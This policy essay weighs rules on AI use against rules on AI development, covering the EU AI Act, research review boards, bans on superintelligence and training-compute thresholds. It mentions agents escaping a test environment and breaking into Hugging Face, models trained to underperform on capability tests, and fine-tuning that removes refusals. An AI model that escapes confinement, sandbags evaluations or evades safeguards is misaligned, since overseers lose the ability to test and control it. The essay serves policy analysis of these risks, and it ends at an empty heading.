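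Howard argues that if a general model can't be made safe, the only way to rule out misuse is to offer the public a narrow, filtered service instead of the model itself. Only a few companies would then have the full model. If AI progress levels off, he thinks licensing would be a nuisance that society could live with. But if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing could make a few companies more powerful than any state, and others would try to steal the models or fight for them.

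A third possibility, which Howard doesn't discuss, is that a model could help someone attack a power grid without being powerful enough to let its owner dominate a country. Testing might then prevent a disaster, and a few companies having better access for some months wouldn't end democracy. The best models of 2026 seem to be in this middle range.

Howard supports regulating high-risk applications such as medicine. He would make people disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and would require safety checks before some of those connections are made. He also suggests that a law could require developers to disclose how they built and trained their models, much like nutrition labels on food, so even he accepts a mild rule on development.

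Writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, Perault (2025) makes a similar case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. Perault points out that if someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't restrict hammer-making. Perault adds that Congress never regulated the technical protocols behind websites and email. Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), argues that if the creators of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, only big businesses with large legal teams could afford to make them.

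The hammer is a good comparison for most AI models, but the law treats cars differently. Drivers cause most crashes, yet carmakers have to fit seat belts and meet crash standards, because these save many lives that traffic law can't, at a modest cost. Even if a frontier model is a general-purpose tool, whether it is more like a hammer or a car depends on how much harm its developer could prevent and how much that would cost.

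### How the EU sorts AI by use

The EU's AI Act has the most developed set of use-based rules. It classifies systems mainly by what they are for. The dates below come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the act in July 2026.

**Prohibited practices.** The act has banned eight practices since February 2, 2025. They include social scoring and, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, inferring the emotions of workers or students from their faces or voices. From December 2, 2026, it also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover.

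**High-risk uses.** One group consists of stand-alone systems in eight listed areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services such as credit
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and democratic processes

The other group is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. In both groups, providers have to manage risks, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible and show that the system meets the requirements. These duties apply to the listed areas from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The EU delayed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

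A provider can keep a system in a listed area out of the high-risk class by documenting that it poses no significant risk. Systems already on the market before the deadline are also exempt from the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. For example, a company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design after the deadline without meeting them. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

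**Transparency duties** cover systems such as chatbots, whose users must be able to tell they are dealing with a machine, and generators of synthetic text, images, audio and video, whose output must carry a machine-readable mark. These duties generally apply from August 2, 2026, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Generators already on the market by then have until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output.

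All other AI systems, such as spam filters and leaf classifiers, carry almost no new duties. Organisations that provide or use AI systems must take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the July amendment made clear that they needn't guarantee any particular level of understanding.

These classes can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and also has to meet the transparency duties.

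### One model, three uses

Suppose three companies build products on the same general-purpose model. One product gives recipe advice, one ranks job applicants, and one monitors students through their webcams during exams.

| Product | Class | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe assistant | Transparency duties | August 2, 2026 |
| Ranking of job applicants | High-risk (employment) | December 2, 2027 |
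| Exam software that flags possible cheating | High-risk (education) | December 2, 2027 |
| The same exam software, if it also infers emotions from students' faces | Prohibited | February 2, 2025 |

The model's parameters are identical in all four rows. The exam company can move from the high-risk class to the prohibited one by adding one feature. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that using a high-risk system may in some cases also be a prohibited practice.

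Most of these differences make sense, because a bad ranking can lose someone a job, while a bad recipe usually just spoils a dinner. But the legal class depends on a product's purpose, so it is a poor guide to what the underlying model can do. If the model can find security flaws in a bank's software, a clever user may be able to get the recipe assistant to do it, and the assistant's legal class will stay the same.

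It also matters who has to comply. If an employer turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants, the employer takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. The chatbot's original provider must then supply documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this by clearly stating beforehand that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer who ignored that statement would have to fulfil all the legal duties with little of the information needed to do so.

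### What use rules do well

Rules on how AI is used don't restrict most research. The leaf team can train any model it likes, and so can a university group working on face recognition, as long as nobody uses the result in a regulated way. The EU takes this approach even in its new ban on sexual images. According to the amendment's preamble, the ban shouldn't prevent providers from developing the technical capability to generate or manipulate images.

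Rules on use also deal with harms that people can name. Under the AI Act, a job applicant rejected by a hiring model could ask for an explanation and complain to a public authority, according to EduVerse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to education law. Testing the model before its release would help her much less, because the unfairness may come from the employer's data or from how the employer set up the ranking.

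Often only the user's circumstances show whether a request is harmful. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* gives the example of a request for help writing a product review, which might come from a real customer or a spammer. A developer can't train a model to tell them apart. The Federal Trade Commission acts against the fake reviews rather than the model's developer, which seems right. Anderljung and colleagues agree that telling harmful use from beneficial use may depend on context the developer can't see.

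Rules on how AI is used can also draw on regulators who know their field. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* cites HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which predates most medical AI but still governs how such tools handle patients' data. A health regulator already understands the harm a missed diagnosis can do, and it doesn't need to know how many operations it took to train a diagnostic tool.

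A list of regulated uses goes out of date because people keep finding new uses for general-purpose models. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian members of parliament that nobody can count all the applications of a tool like ChatGPT, and that for the more extreme risks, regulating applications one by one is a losing game of "whac-a-mole". The EU's list of prohibited AI practices grew from eight to ten in its first two years, after apps that undress people in photographs had already spread widely.

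Supporters of use rules can use the same fact to argue against testing models. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that no test before release could anticipate every task, tool and context, including tools that don't exist yet. It recommends continuous evaluation in the real world instead. Both arguments are sound as far as they go, because a list of uses and a test of the model will each have gaps, but those gaps may be in different places.

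### Harm during training and testing

The break-ins of 2026 happened while developers were training and testing models, before any customer was involved. Howard could reply that running an agent on a test machine already counts as use, since he defines use as connecting a model to a system that can do something. OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face only because they had computers to work with.

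That reply preserves his principle, but a rule on use that broad also regulates development in practice. The line between training and use has also become harder to draw since 2023. A model learning to predict text isn't connected to anything, but developers now also train agents by letting them attempt tasks with real software, so training itself involves acting.

Another possible reply is to strengthen criminal law. Laws against computer intrusion usually require intent, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face. A legislature could make it a crime to run a dangerous agent recklessly, which would worry executives more than a fine of a few thousand dollars. But prosecutors would depend heavily on companies to report their own incidents, and fewer companies would do so if reporting might lead to a prison sentence. A duty to secure the test machines avoids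 that problem, because an inspector can check them before anything goes wrong.

### People who ignore the law

Making a biological weapon is already illegal, so a rule against using AI to make one adds little. Perault recommends better enforcement of existing law, with technical training for prosecutors and more cooperation between agencies. This should work well against people who fear getting caught.

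The threat of punishment works much less well against people who expect to die in their own attack or who live beyond the reach of the courts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 990 people a year would use a model to commit fraud, stealing $50,000 each, or about $50 million in total. Another ten want to cause a disaster, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $10 billion of damage, for an expected total of $100 million. If better enforcement deters half the fraudsters and none of the ten, it prevents about $25 million of harm but does not reduce the expected $100 million.

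Better defences are a stronger reply, because they work even against people who can't be deterred. Howard suggests protecting sensitive infrastructure such as chemical laboratories and, if they prove dangerous, benchtop DNA printers. He thinks advanced AI could help find the weak points, because an AI system has to identify a weakness before it can exploit it. He concedes that fixing them could be a big job, but says it would be much smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computing devices.

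That comparison is fair to the most extreme proposals he was answering, which involved surveillance of ordinary computers, but much less fair to a rule requiring a dozen companies to test their models before release. Such tests would also give defenders time to decide which laboratories or power stations to protect first.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer can't block misuse of a model whose weights it has published. A rule on how AI is used still applies to everyone who downloads the model, but the authorities would have to find each offender separately.

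*Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* treats this lack of control as a reason not to blame the provider of an open-weight model for what others do with it. That seems fair once the weights are public. But the provider controls them until then, so a check before release may be the last chance to prevent misuse at the source.

Howard replies that open models make society safer, because thousands of independent experts can study them and build defences. He also thinks restrictions are futile, since thieves can copy weights and volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train models. Open-weight models do help defenders, and Hugging Face used one to investigate its intruders. That justifies letting most of them through the check quickly, but it is a weak reason to skip the check. Howard acknowledges that organising gamers on that scale would be difficult. Restrictions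 can also be valuable if they only delay an equivalent model.

The EU's new ban on sexual images applies only when a company markets a product, but it can still affect how the company trains it. A general image generator breaks the ban if people can predictably and repeatedly get it to produce such images and its provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions, which could include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. For open-source releases, the corrective measures that count as reasonable after someone gets around the safeguards depend partly on how the model was distributed. That is sensible, but the provider still can't recall the weights after releasing them.

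### Why the EU added duties for general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 draft law sorted products by purpose. Legislators were still working on it in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the law then had to deal with a product that had hundreds of uses. Six days after the release, the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position. The Parliament followed in June 2023, and the two reached an informal agreement that December, according to European Sources Online.

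The act's preamble, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, gives several reasons for the separate duties, including that companies building on a model need information about it. A start-up that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model can't explain the tool's weaknesses if it knows nothing about the model. So providers of general-purpose models have to document them and inform the companies that build on them. This would be a good reason for a development rule even if AI could never cause a catastrophe.

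Another reason is that some risks come from a model's capabilities and reach, whatever product it ends up in. The preamble's examples include models that copy themselves and models that help with weapons or cyberattacks. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must therefore test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find and protect the models against theft or tampering. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

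Training a large model takes months of planning, so a provider can know beforehand that it will cross the compute threshold. It must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of knowing. According to the preamble, this early notice is especially important for models that a company plans to release as open source, because compliance may be harder to secure after release. Open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

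The law is designed to avoid burdening everyone who works with a general-purpose model. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model is responsible only for its own modification. The duties also start only when a model reaches the market, and earlier research is exempt, so they would do little about an agent that escapes during a test of a model nobody plans to sell.

The model duties have also been quicker to introduce than the high-risk ones. They have applied since August 2, 2025, according to the law firm CMS, more than two years before the rules on hiring software are due to start. One likely reason is that a single AI Office supervises a small number of large model providers, while the high-risk rules need technical standards for many industries and working authorities in 27 countries. It takes time to prepare all the sector regulators to supervise AI, even though they may know their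 fields well.

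## Can dangerous work be recognised by the kind of research?

Rules on use apply once somebody puts a model to work. A government could act earlier by looking at what a research project aims to create. Yampolskiy and Fox proposed this in the early 2010s in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. Narrow AI automates human behaviour in one domain, such as sorting mail or checking spelling. They considered research on it "certainly ethical" and thought it posed no existential risk. AGI could solve problems of any kind and improve its own design, so it might outcompete people everywhere and use up the resources they live on. They called research towards AGI unethical unless careful safety design comes first.

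They wanted to separate the two with review boards like the committees that have overseen university research on human subjects since the 1970s. AI experts with some training in ethics would read each proposal and decide whether it was narrow or might lead to AGI. A project that might lead to AGI could face anything from supervision to a complete ban. The boards would encourage safety research, as long as it wasn't too risky itself.

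Sotala and Yampolskiy describe two proposals. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner suggested a federal board that would review projects in dangerous areas of science and forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson proposed an international treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a field of research raised a "reasonable level of concern". If it did, states would have to regulate the research or temporarily prohibit it. The treaty would also provide for oversight of scientific publications.

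Posner's board wouldn't need to define AGI, because it would judge each project's risk directly. But it would have to estimate that risk before the work began, and the word "undue" is little help with that. Yampolskiy and Fox offer a question that is easier to answer, but it is useful only if the answer indicates how dangerous the project is.

### Where narrow AI ends

Ben Goertzel, who builds AGI systems, and Joel Pitt objected that there is no clear division between narrow AI and AGI, and that attempts to establish criteria have failed. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Goertzel and Pitt concluded that speculative long-term risks were unlikely to lead governments to regulate something so hard to define and so profitable. Sotala and Yampolskiy also use the two categories, but only for simplicity.

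The history of language models mostly supports Goertzel and Pitt. Nearly all of today's models descend from the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. They tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. Translation is a single domain, so a review board would surely have classed the project as narrow. Two years later OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict text, and found that it could also summarise articles and answer questions, though not very well. Several projects that openly aimed at AGI, including Goertzel's, produced nothing close to dangerous. A board that went by researchers' stated aims would have restricted those projects and missed the work that led to today's models.

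Finished models are easier to classify. A mail sorter is clearly different from a frontier model, and EU law already relies on a similar distinction when it places duties on "general-purpose" models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, though, whether a model counts depends on both its training compute and whether it generates language, images or video. A model trained only to play chess wouldn't normally qualify, however much compute it used. So generality can serve as a rough legal line once a model exists, but Yampolskiy and Fox wanted boards to decide before anyone built it.

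Many narrow products are also hard to classify because they now start out as general models. The leaf team could save months by taking an open-weight model that can already interpret photographs and fine-tuning it on pictures of diseased leaves. A board that counted everything inside the product would have to treat the leaf classifier as general AI. It would do better to look only at what the team added, which is the ability to recognise diseased leaves.

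### Narrow models for biology

Yampolskiy and Fox claimed only that narrow AI wouldn't threaten humanity's existence. It could still do a lot of harm, and they mention in the same paper that malware contained some of the most powerful AI of its day. Recent US bills set the threshold for catastrophe at about 50 deaths, and a narrow model might well help someone cause that many.

The most worrying examples are biological design models. They learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, so they can't write prose. Some predict the next letters of a genome as a language model predicts words, and others propose a protein that will fold into a desired shape. Scientists use them to develop medicines, vaccines and enzymes, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to three pioneers of protein design and structure prediction.

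The same skills can also be used for harm. An early warning came in 2022, when scientists at a small American drug company reported that they had changed a chemistry model to favour toxic molecules instead of non-toxic ones. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 candidates, including a known nerve agent, though the scientists made none of them.

The Sanders and Casar press release of September 2026, reprinted by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, warns that AI models can create "never-before-seen viruses". The warning has some basis, since in 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used genome models to design about 300 versions of a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of them worked in the laboratory. But such viruses can't infect people, and the models' developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and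 plants out of the original training data. Skilled biologists also did the laboratory work, which an amateur would find the hardest part.

Another 2025 study, led by Microsoft researchers, bears on the defences that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. The team used protein design models to rewrite known toxins and other dangerous proteins, then checked whether the software that screens DNA orders would recognise the new versions. Many got through. After the software makers improved their products, the programs still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work. The team tested this only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have been harmful. The study is evidence that a narrow model can weaken a defence, and that defenders can repair most of the damage if someone warns them.

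Narrow models can therefore be harmful too. For now, these design models probably help experts more than amateurs, who would get more out of a chatbot that explains each step. That may not last, since a general-purpose agent can operate a design model for someone who doesn't understand it.

Laws aimed at the largest models cover almost no work on biology models. Epoch AI found none above even the EU's compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, at a thousandth of the compute that triggered reporting for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The White House's AI plan that July focused on a later step, the purchase of synthetic DNA. It called for federally funded institutions to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

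A rule based on the kind of research could work unusually well here, because an inspector could check the training data against a list of dangerous viruses. The rule would sometimes restrict harmless work, since vaccine researchers need data on the same viruses. It would also be easy to evade if a developer published the weights of a permitted model, because someone else could then train the model on the missing data. But developers would know whether the rule applied to them.

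### How biologists sort their own experiments

Biologists have classified their research by danger for half a century. In 1974, soon after they learned to splice DNA from different organisms, leading scientists called for a pause in some experiments of this kind. They met the following year at Asilomar in California and agreed on containment rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. They also ruled out a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Yampolskiy and Fox point out that scientists have largely kept to these principles, although breaking them could give a laboratory a competitive edge.

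The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines in 1976. The current version sorts experiments roughly like this:

| Experiment | What the laboratory needs |
|---|---|
| Making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need against it | Approval from the NIH director and a local biosafety committee |
| Cloning genes for toxins that kill in tiny doses | Approval from the NIH and the local committee |
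| Most work with organisms that cause human disease | Approval from the local committee |
| Low-risk work outside the other classes | Notice to the local committee when the work starts |
| Most cloning in a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* | Nothing, because the work is exempt |

The exempt class matters because reviewers can't read everything. Reading all 5.6 million AI projects that GitHub held in 2025, at one hour each, would take 3,500 people a year. Under the NIH's rules, a graduate student who clones a harmless gene in the usual strain doesn't have to submit a form. The rules were much stricter at first, but the NIH relaxed them from 1978 as researchers gained experience without finding the hazards that scientists had feared.

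In 2012 the US government added a policy on dual-use research, meaning research that could help people cause harm as well as prevent it. Extra review applied to projects that used one of 15 listed agents and toxins, including anthrax and Ebola, in one of seven listed kinds of experiment, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. Making bird flu more contagious qualified, but sequencing an ordinary sample of it didn't.

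Lists also miss some dangerous work. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for mice reported that adding one gene to the mousepox virus had produced a strain that killed even vaccinated mice. The result worried people because smallpox is a close relative, but mousepox wasn't on the later list of 15 agents. In 2024 the government issued a new policy that covered many more pathogens and encouraged, but didn't require, institutions to oversee computer models that could directly enable the design of dangerous agents. A year later an executive order told officials to revise or replace that policy, so even biologists haven't settled where to draw the line.

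Still, lists have worked tolerably well in biology. A research proposal names the organism and the planned change, and an inspector can confirm both with a laboratory test. Anthrax is dangerous in every laboratory, and doctors knew what it did to people long before anyone wrote the list. AI research has almost no equivalent. Two proposals might describe the same design, kind of data and training method, and differ only in that one team has four processors and the other has 100,000. Only the second might produce a model that can break into a bank's computers, and its developers may not know until they test it. Government also has less leverage over AI companies, because they don't need research grants that it could threaten to withdraw.

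The biological system's exempt list and its containment rules would both transfer quite well to AI. Officials can name plenty of safe AI projects, such as image classifiers and spam filters that a team trains from scratch on its own data, even if nobody can list every dangerous one. For containment, Yampolskiy and Fox define confinement as preventing an AI from exchanging information with the outside world except through authorised channels, and they count any breach as an escape. By that definition, OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026.

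A list of dangerous experiments could even have included that test. "Measuring how well an agent can attack computers, with its safeguards off" describes a recognisable kind of research, and an inspector could check the network connections before the company began. Such an entry would have covered the Hugging Face case and Anthropic's three incidents, but not the Medicare breach, because that agent was only supposed to be researching medical spending.

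### Bans on superintelligence

Other proposals would prohibit a particular result. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The term usually refers to a theoretical AI that exceeds human intelligence. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress.

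Sanders and Casar, the American bill's sponsors, have already narrowed their definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the plan, defined it to include AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Frontier models on sale at the time arguably met that standard. When the sponsors unveiled the bill on September 23, the definition required AI to exceed human performance across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

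An inspector would still have trouble applying the rule. Suppose she lists 100 kinds of mental work and finds that a model beats the average adult at 80 of them, the average professional at 45 and the best expert at 10. The model is superintelligent compared with the average adult, but not compared with the professional or the expert. She could also change the result by dividing mathematics into 20 domains instead of counting it as one. A regulator could make the rule usable by publishing the list and naming the comparison group, though any such list would be somewhat arbitrary.

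The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An inspector can't test this directly by letting a model try, but she could test whether it can break into networks or copy itself. She would then have to guess whether those skills are enough for the ability that the bill describes, which depends on the world's defences as well as on the model.

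Vagueness matters more here than in a reporting rule because the penalties are severe. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mentions up to 20 years in prison for some violations, and the press release adds a "corporate death penalty". The release compares the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But an engineer who builds a bomb knows what she is making, and an inspector can look for enriched uranium, whereas a company might learn that it had created a superintelligence only after training it.

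The bill therefore needs earlier warning signs. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, after which companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems. The pause would not apply to the leaf classifier, which is far below that threshold. An inspector can at least estimate how many operations were used to train a system.

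The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the last two would cover some ordinary software, such as a poker program that bluffs or a spam filter that retrains itself every night on new messages. The sponsors surely don't mean to ban either, since Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI. The definitions would have to exclude such software, most simply by applying only to systems above the compute threshold.

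Like Asilomar, the bill has support from people who would have to comply with it. Several current employees of AI companies have endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. But the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that favours an enforceable deal with China, called for "a more measured approach", and the bill has little chance in a Republican Congress.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, uses the word "superintelligence" more cautiously. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy that would also plan measures, possibly even nationalisation, to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. A vague definition does less damage there, because officials would use it to make plans for Congress rather than to send people to prison. They would still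 have to deal with President Trump's order to call all AI "super intelligence", which would extend the term even to spam filters.

### AI that develops AI

Casar said that the Sanders bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced models without human input. The press release promises an immediate halt to the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Sotala and Yampolskiy explain why this kind of work might deserve special treatment even if its early results look modest. Let h be the share of the original work that people still have to do, and s the number of times faster that machines do the rest. If one step has to follow another, research speeds up by a factor of

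1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If machines do their share of the work in almost no time, automating half of the work doubles the speed of research, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes as the last of the work is automated, so several years of gradual progress could give a false sense of security. The effect is weaker if machines are slower. If they do their share only 10 times as fast as people (s = 10), perhaps because experiments have to wait for processors, automating half of the work makes research 1.8 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it about 9 times as fast.

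AI can do research "instead of humans" to different degrees. The leaf team might use a program that tries 200 training settings overnight and keeps the best one, which saves a student a month of dull work. At the other extreme, an agent could choose the experiments, write the code, start the training and decide which model replaces it. Frontier companies are presumably somewhere in between. A rule that banned all automated help would apply to almost every programmer who works on AI.

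A rule about permission would be much easier to apply. It could bar agents from starting a training run above a certain size, or changing the code that trains their successors, without a named employee's approval. The company's records would show who approved what, and an inspector could compare them with the activity on its machines. The rule would also need to limit workload, because an employee who approves 300 requests in an eight-hour day has only 96 seconds for each. This seems the most promising way to regulate a kind of AI research, because the work that matters happens in a few companies and leaves records.

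### Limits on research into algorithms

Some people also want to restrict the search for better training methods. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would limit both the size of training runs and some kinds of AI research. Without the limits on research, the limit on training runs would gradually lose its effect. If algorithms kept improving 2.8-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, then after five years a training run of the maximum permitted size would achieve what would have taken about 170 times as much compute when the treaty began.

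The reasoning is sound, but a limit on algorithmic research would be very hard to enforce. An idea for a better algorithm can start on a whiteboard, and researchers often test it first on a small model. If the leaf team finds a trick that halves its training time, neither the team nor an inspector can easily tell whether it would also work on a frontier model. Banning all such tricks would criminalise harmless researchers, and a narrower ban would require someone to find out which tricks work on frontier models.

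Exempting safety research, as Yampolskiy and Fox suggest, wouldn't solve this. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems from human judgements of their behaviour, partly because they thought it would make AI safer. The method later helped turn text predictors into ChatGPT. Sotala and Yampolskiy also admit that nobody knows for certain which kinds of progress to speed up and which to slow down.

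They mention Carl Shulman's suggestion that machines could act as treaty inspectors. An AI system might read all of a laboratory's files but be able to report only violations, which would keep the laboratory's other secrets safe. This would make inspections less intrusive, if both sides trusted the machine. The inspections would still require a definition of forbidden research, which nobody has.

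Controlling large experiments would be more practical. A company usually can't be sure that a new method improves frontier models until it has tried the method at close to full scale, which takes a data centre. A treaty could leave small experiments and published ideas alone and lower the permitted size of training runs as algorithms improved. At the same assumed rate, a limit starting at 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 6 × 10^22 after five years.

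## Can dangerous models be recognised by training compute?

A limit on large experiments needs a measure of size, and the usual one is training compute. A rule of thumb estimates this as 6 × parameters × training tokens. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) explains where the six comes from. Processing one token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the model to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations, adding four more. The rule ignores some work that depends on the length of the text, but this is usually small. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for them the formula should count only the parameters in use.

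The three examples below match the sizes of models that Meta has released in its Llama series.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | None |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^23 and 10^25 |

EU guidelines normally treat a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations. EU law presumes that it poses systemic risk above 10^25. None of the three models reaches the US threshold of 10^26. The smallest falls just short of 10^23 and would have passed it with another 400 billion training tokens. The middle one would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach 10^25.

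A data centre operator can check a developer's compute figure without seeing the model. An Nvidia A100, a common AI processor of the early 2020s, can do at most 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of that speed would need about 50 weeks to train the largest model in the table. A customer who rents a thousand for a month can do less than a tenth of 10^25 operations.

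### Why regulators chose compute

Before a company trains a large model, it can tell a regulator roughly how many operations the training run will take. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, and by then it may already have done harm or been stolen. A rule based on training compute could have applied to the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face attack before anyone tested it, provided the model was large enough.

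Training compute also correlates roughly with capability. According to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, but the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of using compute. It estimates that computing for the main training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26, not counting staff or any other computing. Few start-ups or university groups can spend that much, so a threshold at either level would exempt nearly all developers. The threshold is also fairly hard to evade, because a company that trains less to stay below it will usually get a worse model. By contrast, a company might evade a capability test by training its model to do badly on the test without losing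 the ability.

### Why it should only be a first filter

More training compute tends to make a model better at predicting text, which tends to bring more capabilities, which in turn tend to bring more risk. Each of these links is loose, and Heim and Koessler don't claim that compute measures danger. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the two would have a correlation of only about 0.5. Two models can also have the same training compute even if only one has learned to refuse dangerous requests.

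Heim and Koessler conclude that a measure as crude as training compute should trigger only duties that cost companies little or can be reversed, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The test results should then determine which safeguards the company needs. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full risk assessment only if it does. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) likewise call compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it only to choose which models to examine. Heim and Koessler add that most AI rules, including those on discrimination and copyright, shouldn't depend on compute at all.

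Using a compute threshold to decide which models must be tested is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models, because a harmless model can pass the tests and its developer loses only some time and money. But better tests won't help with dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because nobody has to test them.

### How the EU rule works

A provider can contest the EU's presumption of systemic risk when it notifies the European Commission. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it can argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced models or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the provider hears the decision. If it disagrees, the duties count from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider can't postpone them by contesting the presumption. The largest model in the table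 was among the best in 2024 but is now far behind, so a company with a similar model would seem to have a strong argument.

The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it is as capable or influential as the leading ones. It can do this unprompted or after a warning from its scientific panel. The act lists other evidence to consider, such as the quality of the training data and the number of users. This power can help catch risky models that the compute threshold misses, but only if somebody notices them first.

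Whether a model crosses a compute threshold depends on which operations count toward it. Under the act's preamble, the total includes everything a developer does before release to improve the model's capabilities, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and developers repeat it many times. That was reasonable in 2024, but companies have since put far more computing power into reinforcement learning, so the EU's broader count now looks wiser.

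Somebody who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating a change as significant if it used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the largest model in the table, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the modifier can't be expected to know or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24. For the largest model, that is about a quarter of the threshold that applies when the original figure is known.

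The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), says the one-third test doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later changes count as part of the same model's lifecycle. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a modifier who meets the test is normally responsible only for the modification, but takes on all the systemic-risk duties if the original model poses systemic risk. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

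The test protects the many people who adapt models for ordinary purposes, but it is much worse at finding dangerous changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the original training compute, so someone who trained away a model's refusals would probably use far less than a third of that compute.

### The American threshold

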